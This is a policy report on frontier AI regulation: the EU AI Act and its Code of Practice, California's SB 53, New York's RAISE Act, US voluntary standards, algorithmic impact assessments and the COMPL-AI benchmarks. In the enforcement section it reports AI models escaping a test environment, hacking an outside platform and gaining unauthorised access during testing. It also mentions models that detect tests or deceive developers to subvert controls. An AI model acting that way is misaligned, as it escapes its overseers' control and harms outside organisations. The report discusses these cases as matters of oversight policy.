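The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one, according to European Parliament Research, and it has applied since August 2025. The chapter covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

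The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes such a risk when a model's training compute exceeds a set amount. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), these providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

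The Act does not specify how to test for any of these or how much risk is acceptable. A harmonised standard could cover part of this, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one.

### Nine months to write a Code of Practice

The Act provides for a code of practice to fill the gap. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote successive drafts and invited comments on each. Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the third draft through a survey, as the chairs explain in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, nine months after appointing the chairs.

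EN 18286, the first harmonised AI standard, took more than four times as long as the Code. The chairs of the Code could move faster because they decided the wording themselves after reading the comments, without a ballot or the need for consensus among national standards bodies. They also did not have to write requirements precise enough for an auditor to pass or fail a product. Experts can evidently produce a usable text quickly, but the Code lacks the broad agreement and precision that a harmonised standard needs.

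The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its chairs assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

A company that signs this chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, first writes a Safety and Security Framework. In it, the company must define tiers of risk, justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that let a novice complete steps that normally need a trained biologist.

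During development, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training. It must complete a fuller process before release:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could create.
2. Analyse each risk, using evaluations of the model and other evidence.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in the framework.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and return to the first step.

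The company then reports its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keeps monitoring the model after release. It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

The framework must be "state-of-the-art", so expectations can rise as methods improve without anyone amending the Code. But the AI Office can enforce this requirement only if it knows what the best developers do, and much of that work happens inside the companies.

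### The legal value of a signature

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it face less administrative work than those that prove compliance in other ways. They do not get a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give.

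According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can also withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but it will have to invite signatories to sign each new version. Signatories could decline to sign a stricter version, which gives them some influence over revisions.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. All of these companies still have to comply with the Act if they place covered models on the EU market.

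The chairs doubted that the AI Office had enough people to check compliance and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The chairs suggested that the Commission copy the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which pays above normal government rates and recruits directly from AI companies. They also asked for a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the AI Office has since opened.

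### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself, with access to the model and its source code. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

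There were already signs of weak compliance. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described several major companies' disclosures as vague. In July, OpenAI, which had signed the Code, revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, also a signatory, revealed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

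The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which mostly concerned safety and copyright. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

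OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). This is some evidence that legal powers matter even when companies cooperate. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

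Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have jurisdiction over the incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Companies that sign the Code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover testing, which is one of the stages at which a powerful model is most likely to behave in ways its developer did not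 expect.

### California's SB 53

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill stricter than SB 53, and convened an expert group. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The law applies to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year.

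A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The framework concerns catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the statute, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

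The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 expressly covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer must explain how it manages the risk that such a model circumvents oversight, and it normally sends a summary of its internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. For each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments and any involvement by outside evaluators.

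Another of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer has to describe its approach but does not have to adopt any particular standard, and it could presumably argue that none of the existing ones is suitable. But once a standards body publishes a good test, leaving it out of a public document will be an obvious omission.

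Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Two of the four categories of incident require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers might therefore not have to report an incident in which a model escaped a test and hacked another company without injuring anyone.

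The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum EU fine would be at least 3%. Other provisions protect employees who report dangers, and the risk of such a disclosure may deter a very large company more than the fine.

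There is still little evidence of compliance. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The best-known dispute began in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying its framework required the safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy.

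### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

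New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's two tiers of developer, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and, like California's law, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the Act and can write further rules. Developers must also file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk, and report incidents within 72 hours.

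| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Written framework | For companies that sign the Code | Compulsory for large developers | Compulsory for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Main enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services |
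| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations under the deal announced in December 2025 |

The department's power to make rules could bring New York closer to the EU's model, in which a specialist authority decides over time what a vague duty means. The department could, for example, require developers to report test results in a common format. But it has little experience with AI models and would have to recruit people with that experience.

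### The American case for voluntary standards

The US federal government has generally preferred voluntary standards. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards from private bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. NIST followed this approach in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

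NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing and voluntary standards. CAISI makes agreements with developers to test their models, focusing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. NIST has also tried to speed up standardisation with "zero drafts", which are fairly complete texts that its staff prepare and then hand to a standards body. This could save time at the start of a project, but the body's members would still have to debate the text and vote on it.

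Supporters of this approach argue that companies will share more with government testers who cannot punish them, and that NIST can withdraw bad guidance more easily than a legislature can repeal a bad law. They also point to the government's access to classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, which private testers lack. These are good reasons to have a body like CAISI but weaker reasons to rely on it alone, because a developer can decline to cooperate, and CAISI cannot stop a release or compel a company to fix what testers find.

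A regulator and a voluntary testing centre can coexist, and SB 53 provides for this. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least equivalent to the state's rules. A developer can then choose to follow the federal text, and breaking it counts as a violation of state law. If NIST or CAISI wrote suitable guidance, California could make it binding on developers who chose to follow it, without any action by Congress.

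### Federal pre-emption and the new Congress

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters argue that AI companies operate nationally and can't easily build a different model for each state. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). "Standard" here means a uniform national policy, not a technical standard.

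An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration can sue, but it has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. New York's decision to align its law with California's weakens the argument that state rules conflict, at least for frontier models. That argument would become stronger again if the Department of Financial Services added many requirements of its own or if other states chose different thresholds.

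Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which changed the prospects for federal legislation. Concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the result, according to voter surveys cited in a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Pending bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. One is a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) to make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release.

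Trump can still veto any bill, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A compromise might impose federal duties on developers and pre-empt state laws. Its value for safety would depend on whether the federal duties were at least as strict as the state duties they replaced and whether states could still act on risks that Congress had not foreseen.

### Can consensus standards keep up?

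The strongest argument against waiting for standards on frontier AI is that models advance faster than standards are written. In a July 2025 statement, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Developers have since released more capable successors to all three. An ISO committee that started a standard in July 2025, on the default 36-month track, would still have about nineteen months to go.

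Standards can be written so that they do not depend on a particular model. The Code's four-step process would suit next year's models as well as last year's, and so would a standard for documenting a test or protecting model weights. But developers already have procedures of this kind. California's legislature found that the major companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before SB 53, though not all of them reported consistently. Regulators most need agreed tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and these become outdated fastest.

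They are also the parts experts agree on least. A test result that shows no problems is hard to interpret because a different request or extra software tools might change it, and developers have found that some models can detect when they are being tested. A standard that required today's methods could certify companies for passing a weak test. Dual_EC_DRBG shows the risk of giving a flawed method official status.

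Requiring each developer to choose and explain its own methods avoids locking in one bad test, but it makes the results hard to compare. Two companies may both report that a model is below their threshold for biological risk while using different thresholds, different tests and testers of different skill. Even a modest standard for reporting how a company ran its tests would help, and it could be written without first agreeing on which test is best.

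### Can companies write their own rules?

Without agreed tests, a law may reward companies more for good paperwork than for safe models. Under SB 53, a company that makes strict and specific promises is more likely to face a penalty for breaking them than one that promises little, so lawyers will probably advise clients to use flexible wording. A company can also weaken its framework when a competitor releases a better model, if it publishes the change and its reasons.

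Several features of these laws limit this. Publication lets researchers, journalists and customers compare frameworks, and a company that lowers its threshold just before a release will attract attention. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and employees who know the real test results have some protection if they speak up. But these safeguards work better against dishonesty than against low ambition, because a company can describe a weak framework accurately and follow it fully.

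The EU can deal better with unambitious frameworks because the AI Office does not have to accept a company's own view of acceptable risk. The duty comes from the Act, and the Code is only one way to meet it, so the AI Office can decide that a framework is inadequate even if the company has followed it. To do so convincingly, it needs its own evidence. An open letter to EU leaders in November, described by Uuk, complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' self-declarations and called for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

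The AI Office can begin verification before standards exist by asking many companies the same questions and comparing the answers, as it started to do in August. Supporters of a standards-first approach could argue that inspectors need standards to check against, but over time the answers could show which practices are common, which ones work and where a standard would be useful. Voluntary cooperation would produce a less complete picture, because the companies with the weakest practices have the most reason not to take part.

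## Mandatory impact assessments: Canada, New York City, Colorado and the EU

California and New York make frontier developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks from a model. An impact assessment instead covers one use of a system, such as sorting visa applications, and the organisation using the system often has to write it. Governments can require these assessments before any technical standard exists, because they only need to agree on the questions. Canada's federal government has the longest record of requiring them for automated decisions.

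### Canada's questionnaire

In 2019 Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued a directive on automated decision-making. It binds federal departments but not private companies. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020 that make, or help to make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to any type of technology, including simple rules-based software that replaces or assists an official's judgement and scores that an officer sees before deciding. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, national security systems or experiments that affect no real clients. In 2021 internal reviewers warned that the rules were not broad enough, according to The Logic's *Federal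 rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*.

Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, at the start of the design phase. They complete it again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what they built, and publish this second version. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

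The answers about risk produce a "raw impact score" of up to 169 points. Up to 55 of these points come from questions about data, and up to 52 come from questions about the system's effects, for example on people's rights, health or income. Only 15 come from questions about the algorithm itself. The answers about mitigation produce a separate score of up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as checking data quality, keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

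A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score. Below 80%, the mitigation points have no effect. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level. The table lists the main duties for each level in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's risk framework to Canadian rules.

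| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
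| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, a department must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor results afterwards and tell people how to challenge a decision. If it fails to comply, the Treasury Board, which is itself part of the government, can use any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows.

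### How mitigation changes the level

Suppose a department is building software that recommends which applicants should receive a benefit, and its answers about risk add up to 95 points. That is 56% of the maximum 169, which puts the system at level III. The department then earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, just enough for a 15% deduction. This lowers the risk score to 80.75 points, or 48%, and the system drops to level II.

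Because of the drop, the software may now make the final decision without a human, the head of the department no longer has to approve it, and staff don't have to complete a course on how it works. With one mitigation point fewer, the department would have scored 79% and stayed at level III.

Under this rule, departments benefit from taking precautions, but they can also benefit from a small change in an answer. The deduction matters most for systems just above the boundary between two levels. A system with a raw score of 60% would stay at level III however good its safeguards were, because the deduction would only bring it down to 51%. A department could also get the full deduction without earning any points for consultation, since the other measures are worth 87% of the total.

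The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it can make a system the department understands poorly look safer than it is.

Some results are far from a boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for a system that finds employment insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing. The department received no deduction, but the system was well within level I without one.

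### What departments have published

Canada's public register of assessments had only 18 entries in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, counted 22 that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department (*AI Governance on the Ground*, 2024).

The government has far more AI systems than that. It published its first AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. The difference does not prove that departments ignored the directive, because about 86% of the systems are for internal use, many play no part in decisions about individuals, and 44% were still in development. But people outside government cannot easily tell which of the 409 should have an assessment, because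 the register does not link to the assessments. The law scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, asks for such links and notes that the assessments are meant to be public but only some are.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single assessment, that of the immigration department's system for sorting visitor visa applications made abroad. It compares the published documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically approve an applicant's eligibility, but only an officer can refuse a visa. The department rated the system level II and said it would have "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms.

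Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer. The published assessment reveals little about which facts the system uses or how it separates simple applications from complex ones. The assessment refers to bias tests, audit trails and logs of officers' overrides, but many of those documents are not public.

On Reddit, applicants compared bank balances, family ties and waiting times to work out what officers wanted. One had applied for visas so that family could visit over the summer, and again so that they could help around the birth of a child. Waiting itself seriously affected people in that position, and the researchers argue that the assessment does not adequately capture this effect.

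Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the three topics the study examined closely made up only about 5% of the posts collected. Many complaints were about refusals, which the system does not issue. The study shows that publishing the assessment did not help these applicants understand their results, but it cannot show that the sorting system treated anyone unfairly.

An earlier paper, *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), similarly criticized another Canadian assessment, for a tool that reads employee reviews, because it included little discussion of why the system might go wrong. The scoring gives departments little reason to discuss this, since the algorithm accounts for less than a tenth of the risk points.

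Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that the quality of assessments had improved but remained uneven. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Treasury Board's staff a summary of how the system complies before it goes into use. Departments now have to approve their assessments as well as update them. Approval makes one person answerable for the assessment, although that person may know less about the system than the team that completed it.

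### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower and covers automated tools that private employers use in hiring and promotion. The city council passed it in 2021. When it took effect in July 2023, the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An independent auditor must test each tool every year for race and gender bias. The employer must publish the audit report and post a notice about the tool with the job listing.

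For the main calculation, the auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one (AI Audits USA, an information site). If a tool selects 50% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.36 ÷ 0.50, or 0.72. US employment practice has long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 does not require tools to reach 0.80, and it does not specify what an employer must do if the audit finds bias (Pivot Point Security, a consultancy, 2026). The penalties, from $500 to $1,500 per violation, are for failing to follow the procedure.

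For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices, searching as a job applicant would. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, each from fewer than 5% of the employers.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that gives its recruiters a computer-generated score, but tells them to weigh it against other evidence, may conclude that it needs no audit. One that expects a bad audit result has a reason to decide that it is exempt. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

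Auditors later found problems that exemptions alone are unlikely to explain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to AI Audits USA, the city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The city has since promised to look for violations more actively.

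Even full compliance might not help applicants much. Researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Regulators and discrimination lawyers could make better use of them, but only if employers publish them.

### Colorado's assessments never began

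Colorado passed a much broader law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Organisations using such a system would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and known limitations, the risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk.

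Colorado's law also drew on existing standards. It required a risk management programme and named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether the programme was reasonable. Companies could therefore have built on documents experts had already finished, which was a large advantage over the EU's high-risk rules. This was not enough to save the law, however. Businesses objected to the cost and breadth of the duties, and Governor Jared Polis had signed the bill with reservations.

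The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Colorado legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the law. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the compulsory impact assessment and relies instead on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review.

Colorado therefore provides no evidence on whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination. It does show that available standards do not settle a political dispute over how much a law should demand. The replacement may help individuals more directly, since a rejected applicant can use an explanation. But an explanation comes after the decision, and one person's case may not reveal a pattern that affects thousands.

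### Fundamental rights assessments under the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using them. The requirement takes effect in December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Private employers outside these groups do not have to complete an assessment to use hiring software, although the software's provider must still meet the Act's other requirements. Systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt.

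The assessment must describe:

- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

A city council that wanted to use software to flag possible benefit fraud, for instance, would have to consider how a false accusation could harm a claimant and who would correct it. The provider's instructions should help with the technical risks. The council would then send its results to the national supervisory authority on a template from the AI Office. It would not need the authority's approval before using the software.

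The assessment covers the first use. In similar cases, an organisation can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but must update the information if it changes. If a data protection assessment already covers some of the required points, the new one only has to add what is missing. Public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, though the entries for policing and migration are not public.

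Since the duty has not begun, the best evidence comes from voluntary schemes. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on pilots of its assessment of fundamental rights and algorithms. It found a strong need for public bodies to share knowledge and suggested coordinating their assessments, especially where several municipalities use the same algorithm. That would save work, but a shared assessment could miss local differences. The same fraud software might do less harm in a town where an experienced official checks every flag than in one that suspends payments automatically.

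### Assessments for quantum technologies

Mauritz Kop proposed a Quantum Technology Impact Assessment in 2023, modelled partly on existing assessments for AI and data protection. A development team would use it to identify the ethical, legal, social and policy effects of a quantum application, and would return to it throughout the product's life. Kop, Aboy, Gasser, Cohen and others have published ten principles for responsible quantum innovation, which could supply the assessment's questions. The principles aim to safeguard society against risks, engage the people affected, and advance the technology.

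No law requires an impact assessment for quantum products, and the proposed EU Quantum Act does not appear to add such a requirement. No company or public body seems to have published a completed assessment of a quantum product, so there is no way to tell whether an assessment would change a product's design.

Mandatory impact assessments would be easiest to try on quantum sensors, whose makers can already identify likely buyers and uses. A company that rents out a general-purpose quantum computer would find an assessment much harder, because its customers choose the calculations. It could assess its rules for accepting customers, but it would have to guess at most of the uses.

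### Objections and replies

Canada's form consists largely of closed questions, which are quick to answer and produce scores that officials can compare. Critics often dismiss impact assessments as box-ticking, but expert review can supply the detail that closed questions leave out. In the visa case, Canada's National Research Council reviewed the system and identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. The questionnaire had not included this information. The reviewers also described the model's training data and suggested trying more complex models, but the immigration department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This is good evidence that outside review adds information, although the reviewers paid more attention to the model than to how officers work.

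Self-assessment is a more serious weakness, because a department or company that wants to use a system has an interest in a favourable result. Publishing the assessment lets others challenge it, but they also need the underlying tests, many of which were missing in the visa case. New York requires an independent auditor to do the testing but lets the employer decide whether the law applies. An employer can avoid the audit by deciding that it doesn't, so someone else has to check who is covered.

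Assessors also can't foresee every later use. Canada therefore requires departments to repeat the assessment when they change what a system does, apply it to a different population or use it for another service. Retraining a model doesn't require a new assessment unless it significantly changes how the system works. Exempting routine updates is sensible, since the visa system's reviewers endorsed retraining every three months and a full assessment each time would be expensive. But many small updates can add up to a large change. Regular monitoring could catch this if departments compared the results with the original assessment as well as the previous version.

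Late assessments are a problem well beyond AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a research review, found several studies in which officials carried out assessments after the key policy decisions. In some health cases, the results never reached the decision-makers because the assessors had not finished in time. Canada's requirement to assess systems at the start of design and again before launch is a reasonable response. However, departments only have to publish the final version, so outsiders cannot see whether the first one led to any changes. Publishing both would take little effort and fill the most obvious gap in the evidence.

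An assessment can also measure the wrong thing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a facial recognition system whose accuracy must not differ by more than 10% between groups. That limit does little to measure the distress or lost income of someone the system repeatedly fails to recognise. New York's ratios have the same weakness, and so would automated tests of the model itself. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) includes redress for harm among the components of a sound assessment process. Canada requires a way to challenge decisions, and the EU requires arrangements for complaints, but a New York bias audit does not itself give a rejected applicant a remedy.

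Supporters accept that assessments have limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on the institute's work with Britain's NHS AI Lab to test assessments in health care, and calls them a useful step from principles to practice. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) ask who pays for the work and how organisations respond to the findings. They studied a computer vision pilot in San José, California, with the people it would affect, and a front-page newspaper story about the pilot appeared during their study.

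How organisations respond to mandatory assessments depends partly on what the law requires after a bad result. New York City employers can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, as long as they don't break discrimination law. EU public bodies will have to notify an authority but won't need its permission. Canada imposes the strongest consequences. A high score requires a human to make the final decision, and a very high score requires the Treasury Board's approval. These requirements also give departments their strongest reason to keep the score down.

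## Measuring compliance at the design stage: the COMPL-AI benchmarks

Impact assessments mostly collect written answers, whereas design-stage compliance metrics are tests that developers run while building a system. The results serve as a proxy for compliance with a legal requirement. The best-documented example is COMPL-AI, a set of tests for the EU AI Act that ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI released in October 2024.

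### From a legal phrase to a score

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, such as transparency and technical robustness. It collects the articles that bear on each principle and restates them as 18 technical requirements, using properties of language models that researchers already study. For 12 of these requirements it assembles benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Every score runs from 0 to 1.

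For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but does not define it. The researchers took robustness to mean that a model copes with changes in its input and gives consistent answers, and chose five tests to measure this. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
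| Altered exam questions | Stay as accurate when questions contain typos, dialect or synonyms | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reversed questions | Notice that a small change to a yes-or-no question reverses the answer | 0.867 | 0.283 |
| Reversed film reviews | Notice that a small change to a review reverses its opinion | 0.985 | 0.12 |
| Forecasts | Predict figures that cannot fall, such as a world record, without predicting a fall | 0.78 | 0.58 |
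| Self-consistency | Describe a topic without contradicting itself | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The first test divides a model's accuracy on the altered questions by its accuracy on the originals. Mistral-7B's score of 0.98 means it lost about 2% of its accuracy. It answered only 59% of ordinary questions from the same exam correctly, so a model can be robust in this sense and still often be wrong. In the two reversal tests, the researchers showed the model the original question and its answer before asking the changed one. Random guessing would score about 0.5, but Mistral-7B scored much lower, probably because it tended to repeat the answer it had just seen.

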